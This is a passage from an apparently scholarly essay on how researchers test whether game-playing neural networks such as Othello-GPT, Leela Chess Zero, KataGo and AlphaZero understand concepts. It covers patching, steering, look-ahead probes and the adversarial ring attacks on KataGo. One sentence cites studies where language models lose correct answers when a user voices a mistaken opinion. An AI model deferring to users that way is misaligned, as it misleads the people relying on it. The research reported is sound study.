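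In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for a more strategic concept. Some features seemed to detect stable discs, which can no longer be flipped. But the results varied between training runs of the autoencoder, and Du and colleagues suggest that the features may instead respond to combinations of simpler patterns, such as discs on edges and in corners.

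The two findings about Othello-GPT are compatible. The local rules describe how earlier layers compute the board state, and the editing experiments test what later layers do with it. Editing overwrites the result of that computation, so it would work equally well whether the result came from one general procedure or from hundreds of special cases.

The local rules do count against the stronger claim that the model has grasped the general rule for capturing discs. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, the board representation is good evidence of state-of-the-world understanding, but not of principled understanding. A collection of local rules could also have gaps, though an error rate of 0.01% on random games means that any gaps must be rare in such games.

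Comparing layers suggests that the model relies less on its internal board late in the game. From about the 30th move, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. Editing the board late in the game still worked, with only 0.11 errors on average, so any shortcuts the model uses have not entirely replaced the board.

### Activations outside the normal range

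Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond their recorded range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally fire together, while steering changes only one. At around a hundred times a feature's recorded maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating the same token indefinitely.

Steering a feature outside its normal range can have effects that the feature never has in ordinary use, even if the output remains coherent. Suppose a later neuron detects an unrelated concept and fires when its input exceeds 0.5. The steered feature adds 0.1 times its activation to that input. At the feature's normal maximum of 1, it adds 0.1, and the neuron doesn't fire. At ten times that maximum, it adds 1, and the neuron fires. A researcher would see a real causal effect that doesn't show how the network normally works.

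Anthropic suggests that steering may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. It proposes several alternatives, such as rescaling only features that are already active or changing one feature only when another is present.

Patching avoids extreme values by using activations that the network has actually produced, but it can still combine them in ways that never occur. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that patching a direction can wake a pathway that is normally inactive. Consider a network that copies its input x to its output y through three neurons:

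h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect it but is zero for every input. Suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. Setting the base run's value along that direction to the source's value raises both neurons by 2, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried x to the output.

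The same holds for any pair of inputs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. Ablating the direction is equally misleading. For an input of 1, the ablation leaves h₁ at ½ and h₂ at −½, and the output falls to 0. The researcher could find the mistake by ablating the neurons one at a time, since setting h₁ or h₂ to zero doesn't change the output, while setting h₃ to zero makes it 0.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of such an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The toy network still shows that a perfect result for a direction isn't enough by itself, especially if researchers found the direction by searching for the largest effect.

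Removing a concept altogether can also give misleading results. A researcher might erase every direction from which a probe can read king safety, then check whether the network plays worse. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that this kind of removal can leave part of the concept behind while destroying other features the task requires. If the probe relied partly on the number of nearby attackers, erasing its direction would also damage the network's information about attackers. The network might then play worse even if it had never used king safety.

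A later method called LEACE partly addresses this by guaranteeing that no linear probe can recover the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. But non-linear parts of the network can still recover the concept, and removing it still removes some information about anything strongly correlated with it.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

In the example with invented evaluators, h was a single number that the researcher could match directly to a variable. In a real network, researchers have to search for a mapping between activations and variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they reached 100% interchange accuracy with randomly initialised language models that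 couldn't perform the task.

The accuracy then comes from the mapping rather than the network, much as a powerful probe can compute a concept itself. The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings. This makes high accuracy harder to achieve, but it assumes that networks represent variables as directions, which may not be true for every concept. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network, as they do with probes. If the accuracy is just as high there, it isn't evidence about what the trained network has learned.

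Chen and colleagues found a related problem with circuits. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with every other connection set to zero. They added a penalty for reusing connections to steer the search towards different solutions. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were both 100% accurate but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total. That overlap is very small, though about twice the 46 connections that two random sets of those sizes would share. Only 11 connections were common to all 20 such circuits.

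They also found a circuit of just three connections, forming a single path from the input to the output through one early layer and one attention head. This circuit alone was 86.7% accurate. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names. A researcher who ablated the connections one at a time would have concluded that none of them was important.

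Chen and colleagues argue that the different circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which start working only after damage. They still consider each circuit meaningful and causally relevant, but only as one of many mechanisms for the task.

However, setting more than 95% of a model's connections to zero is a drastic change, and a circuit that can do the task in those conditions may contribute little to the task in an intact model. The choice of ablation also affected how much the circuits varied. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which one older search method examined the attention heads. When they replaced removed connections with zeros, the resulting circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. When they used activations from other prompts, the circuits shared 29%. So some of the variation may come from the abnormal state of the network, although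 an overlap of 29% still leaves large differences between the circuits.

A network can use a concept through several mechanisms, which limits what researchers can conclude from testing only one, however thoroughly. If a chess network can judge king safety through several circuits, a careful study of the best one won't show which circuit determines the evaluation in an unusual position.

### From use to correct use

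The best evidence for the third claim comes from interventions that keep activations within their normal range and change the output in a specific way predicted beforehand. Changes of the same size in other directions should not have that effect. The Othello-GPT experiments meet the requirement for specific predictions better than any steering result described here. Researchers have also run patching experiments on Leela, where the rules of chess allow similarly exact predictions.

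For king safety, a researcher could take two positions that differ only in whether one pawn shields the king, and swap the activations of the supposed king-safety feature between them. The evaluation of each position should move towards that of the other, and the policy head should rate defensive moves differently. If swapping the activations of a feature that represents the pawn's location produces the whole effect, the network could be reacting to the pawn for some reason other than king safety.

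Even a perfect result would not settle the fourth claim, because an intervention replaces the value the network computed with one the researcher chose. The experiment tests what the network does when the feature is set to indicate an exposed king. It skips the step where the network computes whether the king is exposed, so it cannot reveal errors in that step.

Researchers who intervene on a feature therefore still need unusual positions with independently established answers. In those positions, they would first check the feature's value and the network's evaluation without intervening. They would then repeat the interventions, since a feature that has the right effect in the middlegame could have the wrong one in an endgame.

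## Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero and the correct moves it does not play

A chess program's search looks ahead by design. Its network might also look ahead, that is, use information about future moves to choose the present one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using one of Leela's networks with the search switched off. The network has 15 layers, and its policy head alone reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

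### Future moves in the network's activations

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also discarded puzzles that the main network got wrong, since it might have been looking ahead along some other line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

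In one position, White checks by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, which opens the h-file, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move before White moves the knight.

The researchers also guessed where to find this information. The network has separate activations for each square, and the policy head rates a move using only those for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. If the network stores future moves in the same way, the activations on h4 should matter in the example.

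They tested this by activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected the main network's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is its probability. Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the largest reduction from patching any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

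One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), seems to carry this information to where the network uses it. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, each of which sets how much one square receives from another. The researchers zeroed the entry that leads from the third move's landing square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example). This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries had a much smaller effect.

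Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's landing square, so the network couldn't use them to compute what the rook would do there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, a simple probe, given the square where the first move lands, predicted where the third move lands with 92% accuracy. On a network with random weights, its accuracy was 15%.

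These results are good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, at least in difficult tactical puzzles. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also didn't work out the algorithm or test whether the network compares several lines.

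### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict. For the seventh move, their accuracy was low but higher than on a random network. Patching also showed effects from the squares of these later moves.

Cruz then grouped the puzzles by which moves share a landing square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move went elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. The network therefore doesn't seem to have one look-ahead mechanism for all tactics, and studying only sacrifices would make L12H12 look more important than it is.

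Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other. This is evidence that the network considers alternatives, a question the earlier study had left open.

### Reading a move from each layer

These experiments focused on puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for puzzles in which the network seems to find the right move but then plays a different one. They used the logit lens, which reads a choice of move from every layer.

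The technique works because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. If h₀ is the network's representation of the input and uᵢ is what layer i adds, the final activations are roughly

h = h₀ + u₀ + u₁ + … + u₁₄

The logit lens stops this sum early and gives the partial total to the policy head, which converts it into move probabilities as usual. Leela's network rescales the total after each addition, so Sandmann and colleagues set the outputs of the later layers to zero but kept the rescaling.

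The layers were played against each other to check that the readings were meaningful. Choosing the top move from layer 0 gave a rating of 609, compared with 1082 for layer 10, 1670 for layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The last layer therefore improves play by about 600 rating points overall. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the probability of the knight move fell from 53% at layer 12 to 33% at layer 13, then rose to 71% in the final output.

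The lens shows what the policy head would output if it were given earlier activations. In normal operation, the policy head receives only the final activations, so an early reading is not a decision that the network made and later reversed.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. These filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, so forgotten puzzles are not rare among difficult tactics. They also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks.

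The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced it with a quiet move in 68.3%. The first figure is high partly because the filters favour sacrifices. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

### A checkmate dropped in the last two layers

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. White recaptures, and Black gives checkmate. Every other move leaves Black at least four pawns behind. The lens gives these probabilities:

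| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, forcing mate | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2, losing | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen takes g3, losing | 15.0% | 12.3% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8, losing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

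The network already ranks the correct move first at layer 0, but this is weak evidence that it has solved anything. The moves ranked second and third are also queen captures that give check, and both lose. The network may simply favour such captures at this layer.

At layer 12, the probability of the correct capture rises to 88.3% and the probabilities of the other two fall almost to zero, so by this layer the network distinguishes the sacrifice that works from those that don't. This layer also contains the head L12H12. When Sandmann and colleagues cut that head's look-ahead entry, the final probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Information about the next move in the line was therefore still raising the probability of the sacrifice, although not enough for the network to choose it.

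The last two layers then shift most of the probability to retreats. The network moves the queen to c8, which keeps the queen but leaves Black almost five pawns behind.

### Whether the network had found the solution

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern across layers, with somewhat smaller effects. Cutting the entry in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

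These results make it unlikely that look-ahead generally fails in the forgotten puzzles, but they don't show that it produced every correct top move at the intermediate layers. A correct top move at any intermediate layer can qualify a puzzle as forgotten, even if the move ranks first only because the network favors captures.

Sandmann and colleagues then took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 entry displaced that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's strongest other entry. Also cutting a similar entry in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. Information can travel by other routes, so these are minimum estimates of how often the layer-13 answer depended on look-ahead. They establish that dependence for a large minority of the 2,068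 puzzles, not for all 8,648.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the position after the correct move a higher chance of winning than the position after the move the network chose. This comparison requires playing each move and running the network again on the new position, which amounts to a one-move search. It therefore shows only that the network can recognise a good position after the move has been played.

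For the forgotten puzzles, the value head doesn't predict a win in the puzzle position itself. On average, it gives a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing, compared with a 63.0% chance of winning for solved puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the capture and 99.8% after it. If the network had computed that the sacrifice forces mate, that information didn't reach the output trained to predict the result.

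### A late shift towards safety

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers contain a learned tendency to play safe, which is usually sensible but wrong in these puzzles. To measure it, they used the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero. But instead of probing the activations, they calculated how each layer's preferred moves would change a term c:

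Δc = Σₘ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Suppose one move would raise the player's king safety by 20 centipawns and another would lower it by 10. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% scores 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. A later layer that gives them 90% and 10% scores 17.

On 10,000 positions from games between computers, early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. Late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This difference doesn't yet show why the network drops the solutions, because the late layers also play much better chess, and stronger moves may tend to be safer in ordinary positions.

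The researchers therefore tried to reverse the shift by steering. For each term, they calculated the direction in which changing a layer's activations would most increase Δc in the final output. They added a multiple of this direction to the activations on all 64 squares. The best setting pushed against reducing the opponent's threats at layer 13, using a vector half as long as the layer's average activation. They chose this setting on the general puzzles and then tested it on the forgotten ones, excluding the few that were in both sets. The steered network solved 71.7% of the remaining forgotten puzzles.

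On the 10,000 general puzzles, the network with steering solved 519 that it had missed without it, and missed 129 that it had solved, about 1.5% of its earlier successes. The overall success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Random directions helped far less, so the gain doesn't come from just any disturbance of the activations.

The steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. (These figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten ones.) Puzzle solutions often begin with a check, capture or sacrifice, so any change that made the network play more aggressively could raise its score, whether or not caution had caused the original mistake. Such a change might also make the network worse in ordinary games, where most sacrifices lose.

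Two further results support the researchers' explanation. When they steered at layer 2 instead, the forgotten puzzles that the network recovered showed almost no change in the readings from the middle layers. About three quarters of the improvement appeared in the last layer, which is expected if steering weakened whatever normally suppresses the solution there. They also checked whether their directions merely encouraged certain types of move, such as captures and checks. This explained part of the effect, but steering with the two threats terms and the opponent's king safety worked better than a preference for such moves could explain.

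The term for the player's own king safety worked least well of the four. Steering against it helped only in the last layers, with a success rate of 90.9% at best. The evidence for a general bias towards caution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the network overprotects its king. Sandmann and colleagues also have not identified the mechanism behind the override. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step. This suggests that the final block of neurons overrides it, but the researchers don't know what those neurons compute.

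### How search corrects the mistake

The policy head is trained to imitate a search, so training might reward it for dropping a winning sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues ruled this out by running the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to choose the sacrifice, but the researchers think the positions most likely never occurred in training.

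The same result shows why the mistake often does little harm in real play. In the position with the queen sacrifice, the search initially favours the retreat to c8 because the policy rates it much higher than the capture. As visits to the retreat accumulate, the search tries the capture. The value head then rates the position after the capture as almost certainly won, and most later visits go to that move.

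With enough search, Leela solves the forgotten puzzles, although the correct move's low policy rating delays it. When the researchers took the move ratings from layer 13 instead of the last layer, Leela needed less search to solve these puzzles but did worse on those that the full network already solved. Leela did not solve Plaskett's puzzle even with search, and the forced mate there is much longer. Search can correct a poor move rating much more easily when the value head rates the position as winning after a single move.

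### Understanding and action

The network does not play the queen sacrifice, although at layer 12 it gives this correct move a probability of 88.3% and the similar losing captures almost no probability. An intervention also confirms that information about the next move supports the sacrifice. A researcher who examined the network only up to layer 12 would reasonably predict that it plays the move. The correct representation did have a causal effect, but other parts of the network had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

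Something similar may happen in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which correct answers could be read from a model's intermediate layers but were lost by the final layer when the prompt contained false examples or a user expressed a mistaken opinion.

One could say that the network understands these positions but fails to act on its understanding. This description fits the steering result, in which a fairly simple change to the activations restores most of the solutions. It also fits the network's ability to finish the combination once the first move has been played. People often fail to apply what they know under pressure, and we don't usually conclude that they never knew it.

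But the nervous player has concluded that the sacrifice wins. The look-ahead tests show only that the network has information about a future move and that this information raises its rating of the first move. The value head's predictions are evidence that the network has not concluded that the sacrifice wins, since a player who had seen a forced checkmate would not expect to lose.

Someone who accepts a functional-role account might instead say that understanding requires the representation to govern action, but requiring it to determine every move would be too strict. Good players notice many sacrifices and rightly reject most of them, so a representation can influence a decision and still be outweighed. In the forgotten puzzles, the fall from 5.8% to 1.0% shows that information about future moves affects the output, so the network uses this information even where it plays the wrong move.

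The requirement is more reasonable for a forced checkmate, because checkmate ends the game and no amount of safety can outweigh it. Understanding a forced mate includes treating it as decisive. In the 45.6% of forgotten puzzles that end in mate, the network seems to treat it as one consideration that enough safety can outweigh.

The network probably has a partial grasp of these tactics. It can represent moves in the winning line, these representations can influence its choice, and it can recognise the win after the first move has been played. But it doesn't reliably give a forced win enough weight when choosing a move, and it fails mostly in positions that require a sacrifice. To call this a failure to act rather than a failure to understand, we would need evidence that some part of the network represents the win itself before the first move, and not only the moves that lead to it.

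## Tests in unfamiliar cases

A network that understands king safety and one that has only learned which familiar positions are dangerous will give similar assessments of most positions from ordinary games. To tell them apart, researchers can change the position. Some changes, such as swapping White's and Black's positions, should make no difference, while others, such as removing the only pawn that shields a king, should make a large one. Researchers can also test positions so unlike the training data that memorised associations are no longer reliable.

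Tests are most informative when they include both relevant and irrelevant changes. An evaluator that gives every position the same score would pass a test that used only irrelevant changes, and one that gives random scores would pass a test that checked only whether relevant changes altered the score. The invented evaluator that only counted attackers would score both colours alike, and its mistake would appear only when the king was sheltered.

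### Mirrored boards and forced moves

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for pairs of chess positions that must have the same value. If an engine scores the two differently, at least one score is wrong, even if nobody knows which. This lets people find mistakes in a program that plays far better than they do.

The four checks on Leela used a search of 400 positions per evaluation. The first mirrors the position, swapping the two players' places. The second compares the scores before and after the only legal move, and the third does the same for the move Leela recommends. The fourth rotates or reflects boards without pawns or castling rights, where direction makes no difference. Scores use the value head's scale from −1 to 1, so a gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win.

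| Check | Positions | Gap over 0.05 | Gap over 0.25 | Gap over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

Large failures are rare, but some are severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move gave White a chance to checkmate, and after it Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning was 0%.

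The rate for rotated boards may be high partly because the positions were unfamiliar. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, and these were generated at random. The researchers also used the largest gap among seven transformations of each board, which gave Leela more chances to fail than the other checks did.

Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The failure rate depended even more on how the test boards were chosen. With a search of 1,600 positions, random sampling found gaps over 0.5 on 0.05% of boards, while an algorithm that evolved boards to maximise the gap found them on up to 0.5%.

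These checks test the whole program, including its search. Fluri and colleagues also found failures of every type in Stockfish, both with its network and with its hand-written evaluation. The hand-written formulas treat the two colours alike, so the failures after mirroring in that version presumably come from the search, and some of Leela's could too. Researchers would have to repeat the checks on the value head alone to test the network's concepts.

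### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960 (Fischer random chess) shuffles the pieces' starting positions, so opening knowledge is no longer useful, but a knight on a protected central square is still strong. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* used this variant to test a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays ordinary chess at a rating of about 2750 without search.

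The researchers probed for six concepts, including knight outposts, control of the centre and open files. For ordinary chess, they used an existing test suite labelled by theme. For Chess960, expert players labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of two kinds of linear probe, averaged over the six concepts. Guessing would score 50%.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Sparse probe | Logistic regression |
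|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | Ordinary chess | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary chess | Chess960 | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| Both | Both | 82.8% | 75.4% |
| Chess960 | Chess960 | 72.0% | 65.3% |

According to the study's abstract, accuracy fell by 10–20% from ordinary chess to Chess960. The detailed results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Accuracy fell for every concept and every type of probe, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few positions the size of any single fall is uncertain.

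The researchers conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. But a probe is itself a trained model, and it can fail to generalise even if the network generalises. Suppose that knight outposts in the ordinary test suite usually occur alongside a particular pawn structure. A probe might learn to detect the pawn structure instead of the outposts. Its accuracy would then fall on Chess960 positions where outposts occur without that structure, even if the network still represented the outposts well.

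Training a new probe on Chess960 should remove this problem, but accuracy stayed low when the researchers did so, which is some evidence against the network's understanding. However, the new probes had to learn weights for 1,024 activations from at most 240 positions, so they could do badly on any network. The combined test is also inconclusive, because the researchers reported one figure for ordinary and shuffled positions together.

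Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 to 50–65% by layer 15. The researchers describe the later layers as increasingly "alien". McGrath and colleagues had found a different pattern in AlphaZero, where most concepts became easier to read over the early layers and then levelled off. The difference may be partly because the two linear probes read only the activations at the last token, which the model uses to rate a move. Near the output, that token may contain little except the rating, while information about outposts remains at other tokens. A third probe read all the tokens but was the least accurate of the three even on ordinary chess. The study reports no results for a probe on the raw board or an untrained network, so high accuracy in the early layers may come mostly from information already in the input.

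The model's play is better evidence of a failure to generalise. Its strength drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, which the choice of probe can't explain. But the drop doesn't identify the concept responsible. The model could understand outposts and still lose because it mishandles unfamiliar openings or the variant's castling rules. A more precise test would use middlegame positions that could arise in either form of chess but are typical only of Chess960, and check whether the model's move changes when an outpost is added or removed.

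### Rings of stones in Go

The clearest failure in unfamiliar cases comes from the game of Go. Two players place stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, and judging which groups are alive is one of the first skills a beginner learns. In ordinary games, KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, judges this far better than any human.

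In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, could query KataGo's network during its own search, and learned only from its own moves. Its training used 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo superhuman. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games, yet it loses to human amateurs.

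The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance is typically over 99% for most of the game and drops only a move or so before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, in one case after giving it a nine-stone head start.

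KataGo's errors seem to depend on whether the surrounding group forms a ring. A contributor to *Go has been un-solved* compared positions in which one group surrounds another. KataGo consistently misjudged those in which the surrounding group connected back to itself, but judged the others correctly. The rule for capture is the same in both cases, since a group is captured when it runs out of liberties, whatever its shape. Wang and colleagues also compared activations on two boards that differed by one stone, which completed the ring on one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Later training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. This correlation suggests where the fault lies, but it wasn't tested by intervening on the channels.

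KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. At first 0.08% of its practice games started from them, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against one retrained network that searched just 32 positions per move. But researchers could train the adversary further, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested newer networks and stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

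| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Games won by the latest ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' own version, after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Over the nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, but the next adversary always found a variant of the attack. People can barely tell these variants apart and find them about equally easy to defend against. A separately trained adversary beat the final version in 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 positions, so the defence made some attacks much harder.

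One early explanation was that KataGo's convolutional network would struggle to recognise a large ring because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly, and it lost to the same attack, so the convolutional network cannot be the sole cause. Other strong Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt, are also vulnerable. A likely common cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves.

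KataGo's developer supports this explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well but rarely produces rings, and too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over to rings. Rings can differ in size, number of liberties and what they enclose, so adding some examples to the training data leaves many cases uncovered. KataGo's training has continued since May 2024, so current networks may be harder to beat, but a defence against known attacks would not show that they are safe from new ones.

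The ring attack is a clear example of locally triggered competence. If KataGo's concept of a living group were based on liberties and their consequences, closing the ring shouldn't matter so much. KataGo has evidently learned something that matches the concept in almost every position that arises in self-play but fails to match it in some positions that amateurs find simple. A feature labelled "living group" could fire correctly on millions of ordinary positions, and pass intervention tests on all of them, without our detecting this failure.

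Another attack works because KataGo doesn't respond to a change that matters. Under the superko rule, a player may not recreate an earlier board position. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that gets KataGo to give away two stones as if it could recapture, when this rule forbids it. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move. KataGo's developer reports that the network's raw predictions in these positions stay the same whichever superko rule applies. The network receives information about illegal moves as input but doesn't use that information in these cases. Searching a few moves ahead corrects this mistake more easily than the misjudged rings.

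Tests like these need reliable answers, which the strongest available program can't always give. Some specialised solvers can prove the answer. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems about whether a group of stones can survive, all on full-sized boards. A proof covers every reply by the opponent that could affect the group, so it doesn't depend on a network's judgement.

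### Chess fortresses

In some chess positions, material is a poor guide to the result. In a fortress, a side that is well behind in material can still draw because the opponent has no way to break through. For example, White may have a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a lone king in the corner where the pawn would promote. If the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to that corner, White can't drive the king out and the game is a draw. With a bishop of the other colour, White normally wins. The material is the same in both cases, so an evaluator that relies on material alone will get one of them wrong.

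Current engines can look up small endings like this in a tablebase, so these endings are a poor test of understanding unless researchers switch the tablebase off. Fortresses with many blocked pawns are harder because search helps little. The stronger side can shuffle its pieces for dozens of moves and still be ahead in material at the end of every line, so the evaluation has to detect that no progress is possible. Rybka's 2008 loss to Nakamura began when it misjudged a blocked position in a similar way.

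Networks have an advantage over older evaluations here, because a fortress that occurs in self-play ends in a draw and the value head can learn from that result. A rare type of fortress, however, presents the same difficulty as a ring in Go. Stockfish trains on Leela's evaluations, so it could also inherit Leela's mistakes about these positions. If both engines evaluated a fortress as winning, their agreement would therefore be weak evidence that it is.

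A single drawn position that Stockfish 19 scores as winning would show a gap in its evaluation, but not the size of the gap. To measure that, researchers would need many pairs of positions with equal material, where one is a fortress and the other allows a breakthrough. A good evaluator should tell the two positions in each pair apart without search. An evaluator that scores every blocked position as a draw might do well on the fortresses, but it would misjudge the positions that allow a breakthrough.

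### Concepts taught to a network and to grandmasters

Tests in unfamiliar cases can also produce evidence that a network understands a concept. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether concepts found inside AlphaZero would help someone else solve new positions. If a concept were only a list of memorised positions, it should be of little help with positions not on the list.

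They began with AlphaZero's search, which compares a preferred line of play with inferior ones. For each concept they looked for the sparsest vector v that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's activations t moves into the preferred and the inferior line. The vector thus represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases or preserves. For plans that avoid something, the inequality was reversed. Other positions that satisfied the same constraints served as examples of the concept.

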